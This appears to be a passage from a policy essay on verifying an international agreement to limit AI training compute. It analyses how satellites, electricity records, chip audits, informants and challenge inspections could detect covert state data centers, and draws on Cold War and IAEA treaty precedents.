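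Very long runs have another disadvantage. While one project trains slowly on old chips, a competitor can wait, buy better chips, use better methods and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth doing:

longest useful run = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

where each rate is the continuous growth per year. At recent rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement like MIRI's would slow hardware improvement to 6% a year, software improvement to 50% and spending growth to 3%, which raises the answer to about two years. An agreement that succeeded in slowing AI would therefore make patience more worthwhile. A hidden project could take more than five times as long, with less than a fifth of the chips, and its model would still be worth having at the end.

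Better technology makes a covert project easier to hide by reducing the power it needs. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these reduce the power needed by a factor of about 4.8 each year. A model that took a month to train at a 175 MW site could be trained in the same time with about 36 MW a year later and under 8 MW the year after that.

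Under Rahman's slower rates, if energy efficiency also improved by 6% a year, the same fall would take nearly seven years. Limits on chip production and AI research would therefore do a lot to keep satellites and power records useful, even though neither restricts the size of data centers. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of computing or AI ability. They think its purpose is to oversee the most advanced AI long enough for states to prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap.

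The threat from a small hidden site depends on what the agreement is for. Better chips and algorithms help declared projects as well as hidden ones, and the projects with the most computing power usually stay ahead. If states mainly fear that a rival will secretly build the most capable AI, a small hidden site is a limited threat as long as large declared sites keep improving. It is a greater threat if states want nobody to build AI above a certain level of ability, because declared projects must then stop at that level and the hidden site only needs to reach it.

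## How likely is it that a hidden facility would be found?

There is no public case of a state hiding a data center from an AI compute agreement, so nobody can measure how often a verifier would find one. Analysts can still work out how good the methods would have to be. Each method has a false alarm rate and a detection probability, which is the chance that it flags a covert site. The base rate is the share of searched sites that are covert. Time to detection also matters, because finding the site after the model is finished would be too late.

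### One covert site among 20,000

Imagine a country with 20,000 industrial sites large enough to hold a big data center, exactly one of which secretly does. A satellite screen catches covert sites 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. That would be an excellent screen, probably better than anything available now. It would still flag about 200 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is the covert one is only

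0.9 / (0.9 + 200) ≈ 0.45%

The verifier then checks the flagged sites against electricity records, using a test that catches 80% of covert sites and flags 2% of innocent ones. If the two methods err independently, about four innocent sites remain flagged, and the chance that a flagged site is covert rises to 15%. The last row of the table adds a third independent test with the same rates as the electricity test.

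| Tests a site has failed | Chance the covert site is still on the list | Innocent sites on the list | Chance that a listed site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19,999 | 0.005% |
| Satellite screen | 90% | 200 | 0.45% |
| Satellite and electricity | 72% | 4 | 15% |
| Satellite, electricity and one more | 58% | 0.08 | 88% |

Each added test rules out more innocent sites, but it also makes it more likely that the covert site has been dropped from the list. A verifier could instead follow up every site that failed either the satellite or the electricity test. That would keep the covert site on the list 98% of the time, but it would also leave about 600 innocent sites there. A government could easily buy sharper satellite images of them all, but it couldn't demand entry to that many of a rival's factories.

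Odds make the sum quicker:

odds after a test = odds before × detection probability / false alarm rate

A flag from the satellite screen multiplies the odds that a site is a hidden facility by 90, and a flag from the electricity test multiplies them by 40. Starting from odds of 1 in 20,000, a site that both tests flag has odds of 0.18, or a 15% chance, of being a hidden facility. Halving the satellite screen's false alarm rate would double those odds, while raising its detection probability from 90% to 100% would increase them by only a ninth.

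A real verifier wouldn't know whether a covert site existed. If it thought there was a 10% chance of one somewhere in the country, a site that failed both tests would have just under a 2% chance of being covert. If inspectors then visited every such site and found nothing, the verifier could lower its 10% estimate to about 3%. It couldn't go lower because the two tests together would miss a covert site 28% of the time.

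### When both tests make the same mistake

The rise to 15% depends on the two tests giving false alarms for different reasons. Cold stores, chip factories and legal cryptocurrency mines run day and night and need a lot of cooling, so both tests could easily flag them. Suppose 50 of the 200 innocent sites are like this, and the electricity test flags all 50 plus 2% of the other 150. The list holds 53 innocent sites instead of four, and the chance that a listed site is covert drops to 1.3%. Each test could still have the same overall false alarm rate, so an evaluator who tried them separately wouldn't notice the problem. A state hiding a facility would presumably disguise it as one of these 50 sites.

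Both tests can also miss a site for the same reason. For example, a data center inside a military power plant may have neither unusual heat nor its own grid connection. If the tests miss sites independently, only 2% of covert sites get past both. That rises to 10% if the electricity test also misses every site that the satellite screen misses, because the electricity test then catches no additional sites.

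Measuring these error rates would take many deliberately concealed data centers, which are hard to come by. If analysts found 18 out of 20, the true detection probability could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Innocent sites are easy to find, but to show that the false alarm rate was below 1%, analysts would have to examine about 300 of them without a false alarm.

### Large and fast, or small and slow

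A secret run of 10^26 FLOP could use 100,000 H100s for a month or 4,000 for two years. The monthly risk of detection from physical evidence probably falls faster than the number of chips, so the smaller site would be less likely to be found that way, even over two years. But the monthly risk of a leak may hardly fall at all, so the longer run could be more likely to leak.

The monthly chances below are invented to show the trade-off. The last two columns give the chance that the verifier finds the site before the run ends if the chance of a leak each month is 1% or 5%.

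| Length of run | H100 chips | Monthly chance from physical evidence | Found in time, 1% leaks | Found in time, 5% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100,000 | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| 6 months | 16,000 | 5% | 31% | 46% |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 1% | 21% | 52% |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 0% | 21% | 71% |

If leaks are rare, the hider's best choice is a small, slow project, and satellites won't help much to find it. If leaks are common, a two-year project is the worst choice and a medium-sized one is the best. A verifier that improves its human sources therefore pushes covert projects toward sizes that satellites and power records can detect. The table leaves out construction, which adds months of exposure to every project and is probably most visible for the largest.

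### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most prominent attempt to estimate these risks for a real pair of rivals is a supplement to the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario. It considers a Chinese government that starts diverting chips a year before an agreement with the United States. If both sides act competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes this central result in the comments on *Plan A*, a post about further research that the AI Futures Project published a day after the scenario.

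Under that wording, the project would still count as successful at this stage even if American analysts strongly suspected that something was missing.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute diverted | 0.1–1.4% (80% interval) | The team's model, assuming competence on both sides |
| Amount diverted, before any later detection | 1.5 million H100e (median) | The same model |
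| Covert project in the scenario | About 500,000 H100e | Chosen for that branch of the story |
| World total at the start of 2029 | About 200 million H100e | Scenario assumption |
| Slowdown from having a tenth of the compute | 6 times (80% interval 3.5–8) | Best guess |
| Chance that the project stays hidden and is fast enough to win | Under 10% | Judgment |

The figure of 98.5% of chips traced appears in *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. He explains that most chips sit in giant data centers, which are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces. He says customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to most of the rest.

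The figures are only roughly consistent. The median of 1.5 million H100e is 0.75% of the world total. If 1.5% of the world total were untraced, that would be 3 million H100e, slightly above the top of the team's 80% range, so tracing 98.5% looks more like a bad case for the verifier than the expected one. But Alexander also applies the percentage to China's chips alone. If China held a sixth of the world's chips, 1.5% of China's share would be 500,000 H100e, the same as in the scenario.

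The difference between 500,000 and 3 million H100e affects how soon the hidden project would become dangerous. Alexander reports that the untraced chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But by the team's rule of thumb, the larger project would get there about four times as fast as the smaller one, so that estimate is very unlikely to be right for both.

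One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* understood the scenario to mean that a covert project would reach superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why the project would need fourteen years after the 2030 pause to finish work that would have taken about a year without it. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress, and that the covert project would have 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 100 million used for AI research before the pause.

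Extending the rule of thumb to that 200-fold difference would turn one year of work into about 60 years, or between 18 and 120 across the team's range. The scenario's figure is lower, perhaps because the covert project can also read the research that Plan A requires everyone else to publish. The team may not have meant the rule for such a large gap, and no single company would own all 100 million chips. It seems right that having far fewer chips would delay the covert project, but the length of the delay is close to a guess.

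Another reader argued that 1.5 million H100e might equal the computing power of a million or more human brains, and that no secret project should be allowed that much. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so the comparison is a weak way to predict what the project could do. The team replied that covert projects can use published algorithms but don't get new chips, which is why the plan lets declared computing grow so much.

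The final estimate, under 10%, is also weaker evidence about detection than it might seem. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes it as the chance that a covert project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough. If the chance of being fast enough were 20%, the total would stay at or below 10% even if half of all such projects escaped detection. The same reader objected that China might cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded. That is a good argument for penalties, because a small chance of success deters a state only if getting caught has consequences.

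The supplement may not account for chip failures, which would work against a state hiding a facility. A commenter who understood that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use didn't remember the supplement allowing for this. If chips failed at a constant rate, with an average life of five years, fewer than one in seven would survive ten years. The state could store spares or run its chips gently, but either would reduce the computing it had at any one time.

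According to the follow-up post, many team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and substantial uncertainty remains. The team expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but that confidence depends on future lie detectors and on ways to audit AI systems without exposing secrets. Without those, the team is less sure, but still thinks a project of 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered.

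### How chip records change the odds

A verifier can use chip records to work out how much computing is missing, but not where it is. Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well such accounting works today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing does not appear in those public sources.

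An agreement should work better than export controls, because both governments would audit the chipmakers under Plan A, while China has no reason to help the United States enforce export controls. Many smuggled chips are also presumably in ordinary commercial data centers that China would declare. Still, there are probably more smuggled chips in total than the scenario's covert project has, and auditing new sales won't locate chips that crossed the border years ago.

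Trade records can expose small shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value of about $13.4 million would buy 430 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, or fewer than nine per shipment, which no satellite could find. But that total is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

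An audit of the world's chips would have to be accurate to within 0.25% to detect that 500,000 H100e were missing from a total of 200 million. If just 1% of the world's chips broke in a year, the scrap would amount to 2 million H100e, four times as much as the covert project needs. Inspectors would have to watch broken chips being destroyed, because a state could otherwise report working ones as scrap.

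If auditors found a shortfall of 500,000 H100e, the verifier would have more reason to suspect a covert project, and analysts could estimate how much power it would need. Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance of a covert project at 10%. If a shortfall of this size would turn up in 80% of cases with a covert project and 10% of cases without one, finding it would raise that chance to 47%. The missing chips would need between 100 and 350 MW of IT power, based on the efficiencies Epoch AI gives for the newest operating building at Google's Omaha site and the last one planned there. Satellites could easily detect a single site of that size, so the state would have a strong reason to split the chips among smaller sites.

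### Informants and spies

The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each of them had a 0.1% chance per year of telling the verifier, and they decided independently, then

chance of a leak in a year = 1 − 0.999^(number of people)

A team of 287 people, the number of named contributors to GPT-4, would have a 25% chance of a leak each year. A team of 1,254, the number named for Gemini, would have a 71% chance. These are roughly 2% and 10% a month, so the 5% column in the earlier table falls between them.

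People in a secret project don't decide independently whether to talk, though. They live under the same surveillance and have seen the same colleagues punished, so if one of them is too frightened to talk, the others probably are too. A government can also choose people who would fear for their families. The formula therefore overstates the chance that someone in a large, tightly controlled team will talk.

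Espionage could expose a covert project even if no insider came forward. The commenter who raised the problem of broken chips put the chance of this at over 70%, but offered no data and assumed that both powers had dismantled their chip factories and would bomb a cheater. Another participant doubted that fear of AI would keep states honest, since each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding the agreed limit.

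Tips can also be false, because rewards attract people who invent stories and a state could plant false reports to use up its rival's inspections. Even so, a tip helps greatly if it narrows the search. Suppose an informant says that the covert site is in a province with 500 of the 20,000 industrial sites. If the tip is certainly true, a site there that fails the satellite screen has a 15% chance of being covert, even before any second test. Nationwide, a site would have to fail both tests to reach that chance. A site in the province that fails both has an 88% chance of being covert, or 78% if the tip is only as likely to be true as false.

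### How much weight should remote sensing carry?

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a state can evade them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hope to detect secret data centers. The Federation of American Scientists views satellite images more favorably, as an independent layer of verification within a wider toolkit, partly because company publications aren't reliable enough to use alone.

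The skeptics have the better case about searching a whole country. In the example, even a very good satellite screen left the verifier with a 0.45% chance, which is too low for any government to act on. But the Federation of American Scientists is right about using satellites to choose where to send inspectors after a tip or a shortfall in the chip records. The same screen, with the same error rates, could then provide most of the evidence for a visit. Small sites are an exception because satellites can't detect a container with 16 H100s in it, even after a tip.

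Satellite images and chip records fail for different reasons. A state can defeat the records by falsifying its inventory or buying through front companies, but this doesn't hide its cooling towers. If it builds underground, it can hide most of the building but still has to explain the missing chips. Two kinds of chip record, such as a seller's invoices and a buyer's inventory, may both be wrong about the same smuggled shipment, so a second record would often add less than a mediocre satellite image.

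Better monitoring of declared sites may make the search for hidden ones more important. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a jointly verified facility to run checks without exposing secrets. Such hardware works only where the verifier has been able to install it. Once a state can no longer cheat at its declared sites, a hidden site is its main remaining way to cheat, so the verifier should start its search by assuming a higher probability that one exists.

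## What would an agreement have to require for these methods to work?

An agreement can require the inspected state to declare its sites, keep their cooling equipment visible to satellites, accept power meters and admit inspectors at short notice. Most of these obligations have precedents in nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The history of those treaties also shows that disputes can last a long time after a satellite has photographed the evidence.

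### Declarations and the cap

A declaration gives the verifier a claim to test. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that the verifier then only has to find a discrepancy with the state's declaration.

MIRI's draft requires a register of each large cluster's location, the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and the links between them. It doesn't require power or cooling capacity. A verifier needs both to check the chip count from outside, along with the ratings of the substation and any on-site generators. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, comes closer with a confidential hardware inventory that includes cooling systems, the data center version of the itemized list of nuclear material that nuclear facilities give the IAEA. Krawec rates the inventory's feasibility as low for now because there is no central body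 that could demand it.

The cap needs a margin for error, since estimates from satellite images are often wrong by up to 40%. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, faced the same problem, because the United States and the Soviet Union had to estimate the size of each other's explosions from distant seismic readings. These estimates could be off by roughly a factor of two, so the two countries agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The US government still accused the Soviet Union of likely violations in the 1980s. The treaty took effect only in December 1990, after both sides had accepted measurements at the test sites.

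An AI agreement could avoid some of this trouble by setting its cap well below the size that worries its members. If they fear 200 MW sites, they could cap sites at 100 MW and investigate any satellite estimate above 140 MW. With the errors described earlier, this rule would flag about 91% of 200 MW sites. Where the verifier has its own meters, it could investigate any reading above 101 MW.

The cap also needs a date for revision. At the recent pace of improvement in chips, a 100 MW cap would have to fall to about 25 MW within three years to hold computing capacity constant. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower limit. If the agreement itself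 scheduled the reductions, the cap would keep falling unless both countries agreed to stop it.

### Keeping the evidence in view

Wasil and colleagues think remote sensing of data centers would be more effective if an agreement included commitments similar to those in US-Soviet arms control treaties. In the SALT I agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or impede them by deliberate concealment, though neither side had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". START I, signed in 1991, repeated both promises and required each side to broadcast the flight data from its missile tests in a form the other could read.

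Under such rules, an operator could put a roof over its servers, as operators always have, but could not hide its chillers under a shed or dazzle a passing satellite with a laser. But exempting current practices would cause problems, because Amazon's standard buildings already have no obvious fans outside, and some operators have good reason to smooth their power draw, which hides the fluctuations in power use that training causes. The agreement would have to list such practices and specify what the operator must provide in return, such as a meter between the batteries and the servers.

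The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, but the Soviet Union had a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask it to open the roofs of the shelters at one of the permitted missile's bases and display the missiles to satellites. A data center operator could do something similar by switching off one building while a thermal satellite passed overhead. The operator would lose a few hours of computing, but the verifier would learn which chillers served that building and what they looked like when idle, which would help it interpret later images.

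Inspectors can learn the most about a building before its walls and floors are finished. The IAEA visits nuclear facilities during construction to compare them with their declared designs, but this works only if the state declares them early enough. Until 1992, states normally had to send design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA then began asking for this information as soon as a state decided to build. Iran had not accepted the new rule when an opposition group exposed its unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, so it could argue that it had not yet had to declare the plant. If inspectors of data centers got only 180 days' notice before the first chips arrived, they would probably miss the foundations and the buried pipes and cables, because large data centers take a year or more to build.

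MIRI's draft would require states to accept continuous monitoring at declared sites, and this monitoring may include power and heat measurements. For the methods described here to work, the agreement should also give inspectors the right to choose where the meters go, to trace the pipes and cables around them, and to return for recalibration.

The draft aims to keep AI chips apart from other computers, as START I kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. At a mixed site where ordinary computers use 30 MW of IT power, an operator could replace them with about 20,000 H100s without changing the site's total power use. Scher and colleagues concede that many data centers mix the two today, and that separating them might cause more inconvenience than monitoring them together. Giving the AI halls their own feeders and meters would provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

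Distance from military bases is probably more important. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an inspector can walk past AI hardware without learning much that is sensitive, but could learn a great deal by walking past advanced weapons. A state with an AI data center on a weapons base would therefore have an honest reason to refuse an inspection.

### A radar and a uranium plant

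In 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. It also resembled early-warning radars that American analysts already knew. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and allowed members of the US Congress to visit the site in 1987. In October 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

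The satellites found the building years before it could have operated, and a verifier would hope for the same early warning of a data center. But the dispute took six years to settle, even though the treaty's rule depended on features plainly visible in the photographs. A rule about how an AI site uses its chips would be harder to apply.

Iraq hid its uranium enrichment program much more successfully. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha while secret work went on there and elsewhere. One secret site, at Tarmiya, used magnets to separate uranium, which took a great deal of electricity. Iraq supplied the power through an underground cable from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. The plant had no security fence because it stood inside a large military zone. The United States bombed it in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was.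 Inspectors established its purpose only after the war, with help from a defector.

Tarmiya's electrical load was about that of a data center with 100,000 H100s, but analysts missed its purpose. They have better images today, but a buried cable and a military zone would still hide a site's purpose. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls Iraq a near-miss. Before Iraq's, nobody knew of an advanced secret program in any state that had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

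### How closely does a data center resemble a nuclear plant?

Baker argues that, with some preparation, verifying rules on very large AI projects would mostly pose challenges that nuclear arms control has already overcome. That argument concerns monitoring through the chips themselves, for example with tamper-evident logs of their activity, and applies less well to evidence from power and heat.

| | Nuclear facilities | AI data centers |
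|---|---|---|
| Sites to monitor | Over 700 declared facilities | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 MW |
| What inspectors count | Nuclear material | Chips |
| Traces left after a state clears the site | Radioactive particles, often for years | Cooling plant and power supply, but little sign of what the chips did |
| Time available | IAEA aims to detect missing separated plutonium within a month | 100,000 H100s pass MIRI's training limit in about seven hours |

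The number of sites is manageable in both cases. The lack of traces is a bigger problem, because an inspector who arrives after the chips have been removed can measure how large the site was but can't tell what was trained there.

The IAEA's working methods transfer better to an AI agreement than its instruments do. According to Krawec, the agency combines states' reports, inspectors' findings and information from other sources, and checks each against the others. Wasil and colleagues note that it also uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan inspections. But it reaches a conclusion about each country roughly once a year, and a secret training run could begin and end between reviews. An AI agreement would need automatic alarms at declared sites and a way to act on them within days.

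### From an anomaly to a finding

Many anomalies should be resolved when one party asks about them and the other gives a satisfactory answer. In 1973, American analysts noticed that the Soviet Union was building additional silos of an unfamiliar design, which would violate SALT I if they were for missiles. The United States asked about them privately, and the Soviet Union replied that the silos were launch-control posts. Further intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in 1977.

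An AI agreement could follow the same steps more quickly. If a verifier saw 80 MW of new cooling equipment at a declared warehouse, it would tell the state what it had seen and ask for an explanation by a fixed date. If the state says the building is a cold store, the verifier can look for refrigerated trucks and ask for the electricity bills. Meanwhile, it would take more images by day and night. Asking warns a guilty state, so the verifier should order the first of these images before asking.

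Inspectors can resolve some doubts only by entering the building. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, where satellites had photographed extensive digging. The United States had no right to inspect the site, so it spent months negotiating a visit while promising North Korea more food aid. In May 1999, its inspectors found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for the kind of reactor officials had feared. A right to inspect would have cleared North Korea of this suspicion sooner, and probably with less food aid.

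In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves such "challenge inspections", and its "proactive" decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, has a safer rule. Any member can request a challenge inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

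In those five days, a state could easily remove 16 chips. Removing 100,000 H100s would mean moving about 3,100 racks, which would take more than 150 truckloads at 20 racks each. Satellites would have a fair chance of imaging the trucks, and the chillers and the substation would probably still be there.

The agreement should say in advance what happens if the state refuses. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could treat refusal as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume the refusal hides a more serious one. The best-known example is North Korea. In 1992, IAEA samples from Yongbyon contradicted North Korea's account of the plutonium it had produced, and American satellite photographs showed two places there that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced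 on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, 51 days after the demand, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea still didn't let inspectors into the two places.

A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose the verifier thinks a site has a 15% chance of being a secret data center. If guilty states refuse 80% of inspections and innocent ones refuse 20%, a refusal raises that chance to only about 41%. If innocent states refuse just 2%, it rises to 88%. Keeping AI sites away from military bases and letting hosts cover sensitive equipment during visits would give innocent states fewer reasons to refuse, which would make any remaining refusals much more informative.

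If the technical body can't get enough assurance about what the chips at a declared site are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. Power meters and thermal images are well suited to that check. For an undeclared site, the draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions but leaves room for states to disrupt the project by other means. The verifier would need very strong evidence to justify such disruption.

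### Objections

Military secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Intelligence agencies and armed forces run data centers that they won't want rivals to enter. MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though MIRI admits that other members may find this unfair. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors stationed outside a former missile factory could weigh vehicles leaving the plant, and in some cases X-ray them, without going inside. A meter at a substation outside a military data center could similarly measure its load.

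*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests exempting a few sites from some checks at first and tightening the limit over time. A state could also hand over an encrypted list of its sensitive sites and reveal an entry only when another state challenged it. The verifier could then confirm that the site had been on the list from the start. Exempt sites are the obvious place to cheat, so the agreement should limit their total power as well as their number. Ten sites of 5 MW each could hold 24,000 to 29,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four months.

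Companies will worry about commercial secrets, but Krawec expects them to be more willing to submit inventories if these stay confidential, as reports to the IAEA do. Private firms also have some experience with inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, and foreign inspectors already visit American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies may also adapt their products to avoid the rules. After the United States restricted chip exports to China, Nvidia designed new chips that fell outside the restrictions. If an agreement counted only standard chillers, operators would have a reason to buy another kind of cooler.

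Unequal satellite capabilities would matter less between the United States and China than for other members. A common body could buy commercial images and share them. The Treaty on Open Skies let every member buy copies of the images from any flight, which helped states that had no satellites. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so smaller states can't count on such access lasting. Krawec's most practical proposal, a public database for AI, may help. It would be a version of the IAEA database that gathers relevant news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and independent researchers could build it without any government's permission.

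States also have good reason to fear that a rival would abuse inspections. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A quota limits the opportunities for abuse, as in the New START treaty, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year. But under a quota, each false alarm that inspectors check leaves fewer inspections for real violations. In the earlier example, two tests with overlapping errors left 54 sites on the list, and inspecting them all at 18 a year would take three years. Baker and colleagues would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which protects the accused but could slow the response to a real violation.

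### How soon could it start?

The published estimates range from days to five years, mainly because they concern different tasks.

| Task | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the largest data centers | Days or weeks | Scher and colleagues |
| Count chips and install cameras | Can start immediately, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Build monitoring devices that sit outside the chips | Perhaps several months | *Verification for International AI Governance* |
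| Develop strong monitoring features inside chips | Two to five years | Scher and colleagues |
| Verify rules on data center computing | Not possible today; possible after five years of serious effort | *Verification for International AI Governance* |

MIRI's researchers would rely on inspectors until better technology is ready. As an alternative to the single 120-day deadline, they consider bringing sites under monitoring in stages, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that this would give a state more time to hide its smaller sites. In the version published in July 2026, they still describe their proposal as technically sufficient if implemented today, but say the political will is missing.

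*Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that training can move to many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that states must verify detailed rules, even for sensitive military uses, without exposing secrets. A simple cap on facility size would be easier to verify, so it could start much sooner than the paper's five-year estimate. The cap would mostly have to wait for legal access and trained inspectors, because satellites and electricity meters already exist.

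Negotiators can arrange access quickly when both governments want it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and began inspections the following July. In a 2023 paper, Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system whose powers states can easily extend. But extending those powers can be slow. After the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, the IAEA's board took until 1997 to approve a model agreement giving inspectors wider access to undeclared activities, and each state could still decide whether to sign it.
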